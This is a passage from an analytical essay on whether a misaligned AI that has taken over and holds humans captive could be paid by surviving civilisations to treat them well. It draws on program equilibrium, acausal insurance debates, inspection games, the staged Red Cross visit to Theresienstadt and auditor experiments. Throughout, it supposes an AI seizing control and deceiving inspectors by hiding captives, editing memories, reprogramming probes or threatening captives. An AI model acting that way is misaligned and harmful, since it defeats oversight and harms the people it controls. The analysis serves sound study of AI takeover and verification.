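Game theorists have studied a simpler version of this problem in which two computer programs read each other's code before they act. With the earlier figures, the bargain over captives is a prisoner's dilemma. The buyer values well-treated captives at 40 and barely surviving ones at 5, and the price is 30. Treating the captives well costs the AI 10, while keeping them barely alive costs it 1.

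| | AI treats captives well | AI provides bare survival |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | Buyer gains 10, AI gains 20 | Buyer loses 25, AI gains 29 |
| Buyer doesn't pay | Buyer gains 40, AI loses 10 | Buyer gains 5, AI loses 1 |

Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which each player submits a program. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. In a two-role version for captives, the shared program would pay when it plays the buyer and treat people well when it plays the seller. An AI that submitted any other program would go unpaid and get at most −1 instead of 20.

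This assumes that both sides have the other's true code and have settled on the same text. One extra space would prevent the deal, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes these early constructions as brittle. The result also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that a pair of programs that always defect is also an equilibrium. Reading each other's code makes an honest bargain possible, but buyer and seller could still both end up defecting.

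In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues avoided the need for identical code by having programs prove things about each other. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies versions that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. Its program DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose the buyer's program pays only if it finds a proof that the AI treats its captives well, and the AI's program treats them well only if it finds a proof that the buyer pays. It looks as if each would wait forever for the other.

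They don't, because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. When a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can prove the statement. The statement here is "the buyer pays and the AI treats its captives well". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and do their part, which would make the statement true. The proof system can show this by examining the two programs, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof. The programs find it, and the buyer gains 10 and the AI 20. Andrew Critch extended the theorem to limited searches, provided that the limit is high enough.

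A buyer who uses DUPOC never pays for neglect if the program's proofs are sound. Critch and colleagues prove this in a few lines, since the program cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. The opposite policy, which cooperates unless it finds proof of defection, is much less safe. Limited to proofs of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it would find the proof and defect.

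Two of these kinder programs don't even cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. Suppose the buyer pays unless it can prove neglect, and the AI treats its captives well unless it can prove that it won't be paid. If there were a proof that the buyer doesn't pay and the AI neglects its captives, both programs would find it and act in the way that makes it true. Löb's theorem then implies that there is such a proof, so the buyer doesn't pay and the captives get only bare survival.

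PrudentBot, another program that Barasz and colleagues describe, is closer to Soares's ruthless AI. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore takes advantage of anyone who would cooperate unconditionally. A buyer facing such a seller has to be provably willing to withhold its planets.

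Caspar Oesterheld's "Robust Program Equilibrium" (2019) replaces proofs with simulation. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulated program may also cooperate outright, so the chain of simulations ends after about a hundred runs on average, and both programs always cooperate. An AI that neglects its captives collects 30 only 1 per cent of the time and overall loses an average of 0.7, whereas one that treats them well gains 20.

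The two programs can have different code as long as each runs the other faithfully and neither can detect whether it is being simulated. Oesterheld argued that his method needs less computation than searching for proofs, but Critch and colleagues think a well-designed search could be more efficient than simulation.

All these results assume that the players know what each outcome is worth to the other. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton dropped that assumption in 2022. In their model, players have private information and can commit to disclosing it only to someone whose program commits to using it acceptably. Under suitable conditions, this lets them reach a bargain that no player could improve on without making another worse off, even once everything is known. For instance, an AI might let a buyer see its whole mind if the buyer's program commits not to use the information to cut the price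 or make threats. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites work in which the ability to simulate others sometimes makes everyone worse off because of threats. However, the buyer must be able to check the disclosure, and an AI in another branch has no way to send it.

### Proving "cooperate" and proving "treat well"

In these games, a program cooperates by outputting the letter C, so a proof of cooperation concerns one unambiguous output from one program. But to prove that an AI will treat its captives well, the buyer would need mathematical definitions of freedom, consent and the absence of suffering, which nobody can yet give even for a single brain.

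An AI could offer to prove something simpler, such as that every captive will have 2,000 calories a day and no detectable pain. But that proof could be sound even if the captives were drugged and alone.

The programs in the games also act once and stop, whereas a proof about an AI would have to cover all its successors, like the commitment in Matolcsi's test. A proof about code also can't by itself guarantee people's physical welfare. It might show that the AI will order food whenever stocks are low, but whether people eat depends on harvests, diseases and machines, which the proof would have to describe correctly. This is easier for uploads because their whole world is a program.

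If a deal depends on it, the AI has a reason to design itself so that the buyer can more easily prove how it will behave. For example, it could give a simple guardian program permanent control over the captives' world, and that program might be far easier to understand than the rest of the AI. The buyer would still need to know that the AI had built the guardian, given it control and kept no way to override it.

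### Will the buyer pay?

The seller has its own verification problem, because it never sees the planets it is promised. By the time a civilisation is rich enough to pay, its people are out of danger and nobody can punish them for keeping everything. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi says this worries him. He wants the deal now because he fears for his friends, but a million years after a happy ending he might be a total utilitarian who thinks ten planets are too many to give up. He wants to commit himself publicly so that his present self can, as he puts it, yell at his future self.

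Buck, another commenter, advised against it. He thought people should promise only that, once the danger has passed, they will consider the argument carefully, because acausal trade may be very risky and strong commitments are hard to undo. The computer scientist Wei Dai doubted that a commitment was possible, since nothing people can do today would bind their future selves. He compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his future money on comic books and action figures, a vow he will ignore as an adult.

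Matolcsi accepted the comparison but changed the amount. He thought a child who solemnly promised to spend one hundred-millionth of his adult wealth on action figures would usually keep the promise. Dai replied that future people probably won't feel they owe their former selves anything. He added that people today value extra money less as they get richer, partly because they run out of useful things to buy, but a utilitarian who can always turn more matter into more happy lives won't run out. To such a person, a hundred-millionth of the universe is an enormous number of lives. Ben Pace said he had known adults who honored promises like this to themselves, though he wouldn't believe most people who made one.

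Whether the buyer pays may depend more on its decision theory than on promises. In a case philosophers discuss, a driver will rescue a man dying in the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her from a cash machine in town. Once he reaches the machine, he is safe and could leave without paying. DiGiovanni argued in the thread that the man at the machine would be better off not paying, even though he was earlier better off being someone who would. Soares says he would pay even if he hadn't promised to, because when he imagines not paying, he imagines having died in the desert. Dai used to favour a theory that recommends paying, but he no longer fully endorses it. He says that if his future self follows the theory, it will be because it seems right at the time.

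An AI has to guess which of these people will be in charge. One commenter suggested that it would put the chance of payment at one half and still accept. That is plausible for Matolcsi's simulated takeovers, where halving the expected prize from ten planets to five means that the AI should accept if it sees at least a 1 in 6 chance, rather than 1 in 11, that it is in a test. Doubt about payment matters more when the payment is closer in value to what the AI gives up for it. If the buyer predicts perfectly but the AI thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance that the buyer will keep its word, the payment gap is 0.25. That is less than the 0.3 needed in the earlier example, so the AI would neglect the captives.

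If the branches split recently, some of the AI's captives are close copies of the people who would later pay, so the AI could question or scan these captives to gauge the buyers' sincerity. But it would learn only what the buyers were like before they won, and Matolcsi worries about how winning would change them.

### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt offers a reason for survivors to pay even for strangers. In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he imagines three planets, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control to an AI. Their inhabitants would give as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs on the other planets to spare the people there, and that nobody will rescue a planet that would have broken the agreement. This insurance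 lowers each population's chance of being killed from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8, because its people die only if all three planets lose control.

Soares objects that competent civilisations won't stay in the pool, because by thinking a little longer they can discover that their own risk is low and that some of the others are almost certain to fail. He compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who wants to join a health insurance scheme. Other people may give the smoker money out of kindness, but they won't insure him.

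Greenblatt answers that the smoker should have joined at the age of ten. Before anyone knows which civilisations are competent, all of them would prefer the agreement to taking their chances. He compares this to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, everyone would want to be someone who pays, even though paying gains them nothing once they have seen tails. A civilisation that survives knows it was lucky, but Greenblatt thinks it should still honour the bargain it would have wanted beforehand.

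Soares compares this to a contract that becomes void if the customer reads the small print. He argues that a civilisation's competence is closely tied to how well it reasons, so asking it to decide without using knowledge of its own competence is close to asking it to think badly. He expects capable civilisations to find better uses for an insurance budget, such as paying off the particular AI that a few rogues among their own people might have launched. James Faville, another commenter, replied that the party making the deal would be the AI that a successful civilisation builds, not the civilisation itself. Such an AI could set aside the question of how competent its makers were without reasoning any worse. Faville guessed that humanity had a 30 per cent chance of surviving a misaligned AI through some kind of insurance, if nothing requiring fewer resources had already saved it.

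Failures may also happen together. If the difficulty of controlling AI is such that all three planets succeed or all three fail, the insurance is worthless and each population still has a 1 in 2 chance of dying. Greenblatt accepts that outcomes could be strongly correlated, but thinks that even in bad cases more than one in a thousand civilisations in a position like humanity's would keep control, and that these would be enough to pay for the rest.

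How the captives fare depends on the size of the premium as well as on whether anyone pays it. In Soares's summary of the scheme, each surviving civilisation pays a millionth of its resources. If one civilisation in a thousand survives, and distance, fees and competing offers reduce the payment by another factor of a thousand, each lost population gets about a trillionth of the universe. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people as uploads would take about that much, and his upper figure for preserving the Earth is a thousand times higher. If the premium were a thousandth, the most that his imagined aliens would pay, each population would get about a billionth, just enough to keep people living on their own planet.

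For every payment, the pool would also have to predict both how the AI treats its captives and whether those captives would have paid for others had they won. The second prediction doesn't depend on the AI's conduct, so whenever the pool wrongly rejects an honest population, that population's captor has less reason to treat it well.

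## Inspecting a sample of the captives

A buyer that can reach the captives, however slowly, can gather evidence about their welfare as well as predict it. It might send a probe to their planet, or ask the AI for records and wait a thousand years for the reply. Aliens who will meet the AI in a few million years could examine the captives at the border before paying. None of these buyers could watch everyone all the time, so each has to judge how billions of people live from a small sample.

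### How many captives to check

Suppose the AI mistreats a share x of its captives and an inspector draws k of them at random. Each draw misses the mistreated group with probability 1 − x, so the chance of finding at least one case is

1 − (1 − x)ᵏ.

If the AI mistreats 5 per cent of its captives, an inspector who examines 59 of them at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. The same confidence takes 299 captives if the AI mistreats 1 per cent, and 2,995 if it mistreats one in a thousand. These sample sizes work about as well for a population of eight billion as for one of eight thousand. But if the AI tortures only one person out of eight billion, the inspector would have to examine 95 per cent of humanity to have a 95 per cent chance of finding her.

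Deterring neglect can take far fewer draws than measuring it. In the running example, with a payment of 30 and a saving of 9, the payment gap has to reach 0.3. If the AI neglects every captive, the buyer can inspect any one of them, and the gap equals the chance of an inspection times its accuracy. Accuracy is the chance that the inspector recognises neglect minus the chance that it wrongly reports neglect after good treatment. An inspector who catches 90 per cent of neglectful sellers and wrongly fails 10 per cent of honest ones has an accuracy of 0.8, so the buyer must inspect with a chance of at least 37.5 per cent. If the buyer can inspect with a chance of only 20 per cent, the gap is 0.2 even with a perfect inspector, and the buyer would have to raise the payment to 45.

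The AI gains little by neglecting only a few people. If it neglects a tenth of its captives, it saves 0.9, but a single random draw has a one in ten chance of exposing the neglect, so the AI loses 3 on average if the buyer then withholds everything. More draws become important when mistreating a few people is unusually profitable. Suppose a third party pays the AI 5 for permission to experiment on 1 per cent of the captives. The AI would risk one draw, since its average loss would be only 0.3, but 59 draws would raise that loss to 13.4.

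Withholding everything over one bad case would sometimes punish an honest seller. If one captive in a thousand is miserable for reasons the AI couldn't have prevented, a sample of 59 will include at least one such person about 6 per cent of the time. The buyer could allow a single bad case, but it would then miss some real neglect.

### Why the seller must not know the date

Game theorists study these problems as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who gains by breaking the rules. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport as an example. Nobody would pay if there were no checks, but checking every passenger would waste money because everyone would pay. Neither policy is stable, so the inspectors have to check at random. A passenger who thinks only about money has no reason to dodge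 the fare once the chance of a check reaches the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, that means a check on one trip in twenty. Dividing the AI's saving by its payment in the same way gives the 0.3 for captives.

In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, whereas in the model fines should just cover the cost of the checks. Avenhaus suspects the shortfall was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone's ticket.

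People who also know the date of an inspection can behave better just for that day, as air pollution in the United States shows. Some official monitors measure the air only once every three, six or twelve days, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes online. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) compared satellite readings for places on the six-day schedule and found significantly worse air on days when the monitors were off. Polluters had cut back on monitored days, and cities had issued more air quality warnings then. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) also concluded that this kind of monitoring leads to underreported pollution. Oil & Gas Watch reported that at sites that measured every third day, fine soot was 9 per cent higher when the monitors were off, although the analysis didn't show deliberate cheating at any particular site.

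A random schedule works only if the inspector sticks to it. In Avenhaus's basic model, some passengers still dodge the fare, because inspectors who decide each day whether to check would stop checking if everybody paid. Similarly, once a buyer of good treatment believed that the AI was honest, the buyer would see no point in launching another expensive probe, and an AI that expected this could start to cheat. The inspector can solve this problem by publicly committing to the odds of an inspection while keeping the dates secret, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call leadership. A buyer could make its commitment more credible by launching all its probes at the start, with arrival dates that it can no longer change.

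The AI may still be able to count the probes as they arrive. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods, as in checks for stolen nuclear material. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the other side obeys the rules for as long as visits remain. After the last visit, it can break them freely. Suppose a buyer has one probe for ten centuries, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from getting away with it. By von Stengel's formula, the buyer should give each of the first nine centuries a 1 in 11 chance of the visit and the tenth a 2 in 11 chance. But if the probe arrives in the third century, the captives have no protection for the next seven. The buyer would do better to keep the AI from ever knowing whether another probe is coming. The buyer can't know how often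 the AI has already cheated, but the best schedule in this model doesn't depend on that.

Von Stengel's violators keep whatever they gained before the inspector caught them. An AI that neglected its captives would also keep what it had saved, and a distant buyer can punish it only by withholding money it hasn't yet paid. Suppose that neglect saves the AI 0.9 in each of ten centuries. If the buyer pays 3 at the end of each century and can withhold only that instalment, it needs a 30 per cent chance of inspecting each century. If it instead holds back the full 30 until the end and cancels all of it after one failure, a 5 per cent chance per century is enough, provided that inspections always detect neglect happening at the time. But the AI then has to keep its side of the bargain for a thousand years before it learns whether the buyer will pay.

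Aliens who expect to meet the AI might not need probes. Avenhaus also considers a factory where an inspection at the end of the year is certain to reveal any violation. If the penalty is larger than everything the owner could gain by cheating all year, the owner has no reason to cheat, even if nobody visits before then. Aliens could likewise hold back payment until the meeting and examine the captives then. But the examination would have to reveal everything that happened before the meeting, and altering the captives' memories could hide it. Earlier visits also shorten the time that people suffer before anyone finds out.

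### The visit to Theresienstadt

These calculations assume that the buyer picks names at random from a complete list of the captives, that the AI can't prepare for the inspection, that the inspectors report what they find, and that captives can tell them the truth. On 23 June 1944, hardly any of these assumptions held at Theresienstadt, a fortress town in occupied Czechoslovakia that the Nazis used as a ghetto for Jews, many of whom they later sent to Auschwitz.

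The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which visits prisoners in wartime, had been asking to see the town since 1942. Palmieri (2026), in *What did he really see?*, a history written for the ICRC, recounts that the Germans postponed the visit five times from autumn 1943. They gave permission on 19 June, four days before the visit. The ICRC's delegate, a Swiss doctor named Maurice Rossel, had worked for the organisation only since February and had never visited civilian prisoners of the Nazis.

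The SS, the Nazi force that ran the ghetto, had used the delay to improve its appearance. holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross* describes a new lawn and rose bushes in a square that had been closed to Jews. There were shops, cafés, a bandstand, a bank whose notes were worthless, and a school that never held classes. Workers improved the ground-floor rooms along the visitors' route. In May the SS deported 7,500 people to Auschwitz to make the town look less crowded. On the day of the visit, it barred disabled prisoners from the street and told everyone else to wear their best clothes.

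Rossel and two Danish officials, who had come because of the 466 Danish Jews in the Theresienstadt ghetto, spent about eight hours there, including lunch. SS officers escorted the visitors along a route the SS had checked several times. Paul Eppstein, the head of the Jewish administration, had to give the visitors false figures on deaths and food rations. They could talk to some of the Danes but not freely to anyone else. Rossel reported that conditions were acceptable and that people who came to Theresienstadt were not normally sent elsewhere. That autumn the SS deported more than 18,000 people from the ghetto to Auschwitz.

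Checking a proper register might have exposed the lie. The ICRC already had population figures that left some 30,000 people unaccounted for, and Rossel could not explain the gap when a colleague asked him about it.

Historians disagree about whether Rossel was fooled. Aeschlimann (2005), in *Protection of detainees*, writes that he did not realise what the camp really was. Palmieri thinks he did, and points out that Rossel repeatedly expressed astonishment in his report and noted that the ghetto had food that people couldn't get in Prague. Palmieri also wonders whether Rossel's five photographs of a fire drill were a hint that the visit was staged. The photographs seem weak evidence of this, especially as Rossel still stood by his report in 1979. For a buyer it would make little difference, because an inspector who reports acceptable conditions gets the seller paid whether or not he suspects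 fraud.

The visit also did direct harm, because the SS sent people to Auschwitz partly to improve what the visitors would see. An AI whose payment depended on an inspection might similarly put its worst-off captives into storage before the inspectors arrived. The buyer therefore needs to know who the captives are before the AI learns of the inspection.

### What the Red Cross now insists on

The 1929 Geneva Convention let delegates interview prisoners of war without witnesses only "as a general rule", and it didn't cover civilians. The 1949 Conventions introduced a binding procedure for visits, which Aeschlimann attributes in particular to what happened at Theresienstadt. The ICRC now has five non-negotiable conditions for its visits.

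| What the ICRC requires | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Access to every detainee covered by the agreement | The authorities present a few well-treated people as typical |
| Access to all the premises that detainees use | The authorities show the good rooms and hide people in the others |
| A full list of detainees, or permission to compile one | People disappear between visits and nobody can prove that they were ever there |
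| Private interviews with detainees whom the delegates choose | Guards listen, and detainees are afraid to complain |
| Repeat visits, as often as necessary | Conditions slip back, or guards punish the people who talked |

The ICRC sometimes negotiates for visits at short notice or with none, but surprise is not among the five. Palmieri explains that camp commanders in the Second World War always knew when delegates were coming and had time to tidy up, which made private interviews more important. Prisoners could describe what the camp had been like before the visit. Private interviews are less useful when the captor is an AI that can edit its captives' memories, so a buyer needs surprise visits more than the Red Cross does.

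Inspectors who draw a random sample from an official list will miss any captive left off it, however large the sample. At Abu Ghraib, the American prison in Iraq, soldiers held people for other government agencies without registering them. An army inquiry, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts From Prison Inquiry*, found that on at least one occasion soldiers moved six to eight of these "ghost detainees" around the prison to hide them from a Red Cross team.

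Delegates pass on what a detainee tells them only if the detainee agrees. A buyer that draws a small sample needs a similar rule to protect the people interviewed. If the AI knows which 59 people spoke to the inspector and then loses its payment, it could blame that small group. The buyer could interview many more people than it needs and never reveal which answers counted.

The ICRC also depends on the captor's permission. In an undated statement, the ICRC said it had been unable to see detainees in Israeli facilities since October 2023. It can protest in private, suspend its visits or, in extreme cases, go public. A buyer who has not yet paid can more simply treat a refusal of access as a failed inspection. This gives the AI a reason to grant access, though it may still control everything being inspected.

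### Who pays the inspectors

A probe that stays near the captives for centuries may come to depend on the AI for power and repairs. The AI might also offer to arrange inspections through a supposedly independent body. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit a private auditor's report every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

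An auditor's report cost about 24,000 rupees on average, while taking all the required measurements at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking them. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for tiny airborne particles, but independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of factories below the limit but within a quarter of it, where a reading would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

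The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose half of them, randomly assigned each an auditor, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution where the new ones applied, so the researchers hadn't simply recruited more honest people. The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely.

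Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, nobody can say how much each contributed. Some false reporting also continued, as auditors under the new rules put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' own measurements. Still, a buyer could copy most of this design by choosing and paying its own inspectors, then sending others without warning to re-examine a fifth of the captives.

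The engineers in Gujarat could go home after work, and the factories couldn't control their thoughts. By contrast, an AI that has conquered a planet might capture a probe and reprogram it to send back good news. A second probe helps only if the AI doesn't find it or can't make it give the same report as the first.

### What a proof about an upload can show

A buyer who pays for uploads to be treated well could ask for mathematical evidence instead of a visit. One method, remote attestation, already exists in commercial computer chips. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the chip's signature. When the chip loads a program, it computes a short fingerprint that would differ if anyone had changed the program. The buyer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint. If the signature is valid, a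 chip with that key was running that program after the number arrived.

A check that relies on a chip is only as trustworthy as the chip. Researchers with physical access to commercial chips have extracted secret keys from them, and an AI that rules the Earth would also own the chip factories. Aliens could send chips of their own, but the AI would have thousands of years to take them apart.

Proofs of correct computation don't depend on the hardware. The AI records every step of the program's run and encodes the record so that one false step would spoil a large part of it, say half. It then sends the buyer a fingerprint of the whole encoded record, so it can't change the record later without the buyer noticing. After receiving the fingerprint, the buyer chooses some entries at random and checks them. By the same sampling formula, with x equal to one half, the chance that 40 checks all miss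 the error is about one in a trillion. The buyer doesn't have to run the program again.

Buyer and seller can do this with a single message, which matters when a reply takes a thousand years. The AI uses the fingerprint to choose the entries, by a fixed rule whose results nobody can predict, and sends everything together. It could secretly make false records until one happened to pass, but each extra check halves an attempt's chance of success, so 200 more checks would offset about 10⁶⁰ attempts.

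The computing required is a bigger obstacle. With present methods, proving that a program ran correctly can take thousands of times more computing than running it, so an AI would require a much higher payment to prove every moment of billions of lives. It could instead send a fingerprint of the whole history and prove only a few days, chosen by the same kind of rule so that it couldn't prepare them in advance.

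With such a proof, the buyer could confirm that an upload's program ran for fifty years and that nobody edited her mind from outside. It still wouldn't know whether the computations involved suffering. Rossel's photographs of Theresienstadt, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum now displays, have a similar limitation. They are genuine pictures of children playing outside, but a viewer can't tell from them how those children lived the rest of the time.

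The proof also could not rule out copies on other machines. Computers give off heat, so a distant buyer might try to use that heat to estimate how much computing the AI does and compare the estimate with what the AI admits to. If running everyone as uploads takes a trillionth of the AI's resources, as Greenblatt guesses, a thousand secret copies of the whole population would take a billionth. To notice them, the buyer would have to account for the AI's energy use to better than one part in a billion.

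### Sampling models of the seller

A buyer in another branch can sample only models that it builds itself, because it can't send a probe or receive a signature. For instance, it could simulate 59 different AIs and examine the captives of each. If at least 5 per cent of the AIs it might have picked were cruel, it would have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

The tricks of Theresienstadt wouldn't work inside a simulation, where the buyer can see everything. But the 59 AIs have to differ in ways that could affect how they treat people. If they are all trivial variations on the same program, the buyer has in effect checked one AI 59 times. A larger sample also doesn't answer Soares's objection that the buyer doesn't know which AIs to simulate, because if the real captor isn't on the buyer's list, no sample drawn from that list will include it.

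## Reputation among many buyers

An AI that expects to keep selling has more to lose than the current payment. Aliens who discover that it neglected its captives can stop buying from it and warn other civilisations. Even a small chance of discovery may deter neglect if the AI values future sales enough.

### What future trade is worth

Suppose a buyer pays once in every period, such as a century, until it discovers mistreatment. The AI makes a profit of v in each period in which it treats its captives well. If it neglects them for one period, it keeps the saving, but there is a chance m that the buyer finds out and never pays again. Let δ be the weight the AI gives to income one period later, compared with income now. It is lower if the AI is impatient or thinks the trade might end for other reasons. Future profits are worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). The AI gains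 nothing from neglect if

saving ≤ m × δ × v / (1 − δ).

This has the same form as Malcomson's rule for repeated dealings, but it includes only the seller's profits. In the running example, the buyer pays 30 and good treatment costs 10, so v is 20. Neglect saves the seller 9. If discovery is certain, δ must be at least about 0.31. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent, δ must be at least about 0.98. If there is no chance of discovery, no δ is high enough, so even an AI that plans billions of years ahead would neglect its captives.

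Distance makes the condition harder to meet. If the buyer lives a thousand light years away, its payments keep arriving for 2,000 years after the neglect begins. With yearly payments, the AI would save 9 a year for 2,000 years and then lose 20 a year. Even if discovery is certain, the AI will neglect the captives unless it values income 2,000 years away at 31 per cent or more of income today, which means discounting the future by less than about 0.06 per cent a year.

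Having more buyers helps if they hear about any neglect. Suppose ten civilisations each pay for a separate population of uploads, and the AI neglects one population for one period.

| Chance that someone discovers the neglect | δ needed if only one buyer hears | δ needed if all ten buyers hear |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 0% | None is high enough | None is high enough |

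An AI that neglects all ten populations saves ten times as much as one that neglects a single population, but it also gives the buyers ten chances to discover the neglect. If each chance is only 1 per cent, the two effects roughly cancel, and the δ needed stays at about 0.82. If the neglect of even one population is certain to be discovered, the extra chances add nothing, and the δ needed rises from 0.04 to 0.31. If the buyers never talk to each other, having ten of them is no better than having one.

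The condition assumes that buyers never accuse an honest seller by mistake. If they do, the AI will eventually lose its business however well it behaves, so it has less to protect. Patience can make up for neglect being rarely discovered, but with the same figures, even a perfectly patient AI has no reason to treat people well unless an accusation is at least 1.45 times as likely under neglect as under good treatment.

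Reputation also works only if no deal is known in advance to be the last. In a known last deal, the AI would have no future business to protect, so it would neglect its captives, and a buyer who expected this wouldn't pay. The deal before it would then become the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier deal, back to the first.

### A price worth keeping

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when customers can rely on a firm's promises without courts to enforce them. They assumed that customers freely tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one of them loses them all. They found that customers still can't rely on the firm if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, because the firm then makes no profit from honest sales and loses nothing when its customers leave. Customers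 have to pay more than the product costs to make, so that the firm has a stream of profits worth keeping.

At an interest rate of 5 per cent per period, future profits are worth 20 times one period's profit. If discovery is certain, a price of 10.45 for treatment that costs 10 gives the AI just enough future profit to deter it from cheating. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent, the price must be at least 55. But the buyer values good treatment at only 40, so it would do better not to buy.

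A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, because a cheating firm can sell more at that price before anyone notices. In Klein and Leffler's model, a high enough price still deters cheating at 5 per cent interest as long as cheating doesn't increase the firm's output by more than 20 times. A factory could rarely expand that much, but an AI could copy an upload a million times. If buyers paid for every copy, raising the price might make neglect more attractive. A buyer can avoid this by limiting how many captives it will pay for.

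Klein and Leffler also point out that a firm has more to lose if it has invested in things it can't use or sell elsewhere. An AI could similarly build comfortable habitats that are useful only for housing people. It would then save less by neglecting its captives, because it couldn't get back what it had spent on their homes.

### Strangers, traders and ratings

Customers don't always know whom they are dealing with. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even if its members know only what has happened to them. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains the strategy. In every period, each member plays a prisoner's dilemma with a random partner, and nobody can recognise anyone. Members cooperate until somebody cheats them, then cheat everyone they meet. Cheating therefore spreads and eventually reaches whoever started it, so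 sufficiently patient members don't cheat first.

Cheating spreads quickly. If the number of cheats doubles in each period, it reaches a thousand in about ten periods and a million in about twenty, so a single mistake can destroy cooperation for everyone. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that the community can recover from mistakes if it occasionally declares an amnesty and everyone cooperates again.

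The strategy works less well between buyers and sellers. Under it, a customer cheated in the first period should refuse to buy from the next seller, but that seller is probably honest, so she would only hurt herself. In 2019, Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz found a solution in which victims start punishing only after a long delay, when they can expect many others to join in. Civilisations thousands of light years apart seem unlikely to arrive at such an elaborate arrangement by themselves.

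*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a more serious problem for large communities. If each member has even a tiny fixed chance of being someone who always cheats, cooperation among strangers who can't recognise each other almost disappears once the population is large enough, however patient they are. Wolitzky concludes that large communities have to punish individuals, which takes a lot of information and communication. Kandori's other main result supports this. Members can achieve any outcome that benefits them all if everyone carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that the community updates systematically.

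The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean and hired each other as agents in distant ports. The economist Avner Greif studied their letters, which survived in a Cairo synagogue. He argued that the traders shared news about dishonest agents and refused to hire any agent who had cheated one of them. An agent therefore risked his whole career by stealing from one merchant. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note in *Sustaining Cooperation* that the threat of exclusion is powerful in small groups whose members can observe each other accurately.

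The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed Greif's account in 2012, arguing that the letters don't show the whole community boycotting cheats and that the merchants also relied on courts. Greif replied that they had misread the evidence. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the Maghribis are a poor model for civilisations that have no court. Even on Greif's account, a merchant could eventually check on his agent by counting his money and comparing the agent's prices with those in other merchants' letters, while a buyer of good treatment has nothing similar to check.

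Modern online markets use ratings, and Wolitzky cites a large literature showing that they work in practice. But ratings have two weaknesses that an AI could exploit. The first is that someone with bad ratings can rejoin under a new name. An AI that holds all the surviving humans can't easily pass for a newcomer, but it could hand them to a successor and announce that their previous holder was gone. The second is that users may be afraid to complain. In 2006 and 2007, eBay sellers often gave bad ratings to buyers who had rated them badly, and in 2008 eBay stopped sellers from doing so. An AI could discourage complaints more cruelly, by threatening to hurt its captives if a buyer shares its findings.

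### Goods whose quality the buyer never learns

All these arrangements depend on victims knowing they were cheated. Economists distinguish goods by when buyers learn their quality. People can inspect clothes before they buy them and learn what a wine is like when they drink it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni named a third group, credence goods, whose quality buyers may not be able to judge even afterwards.

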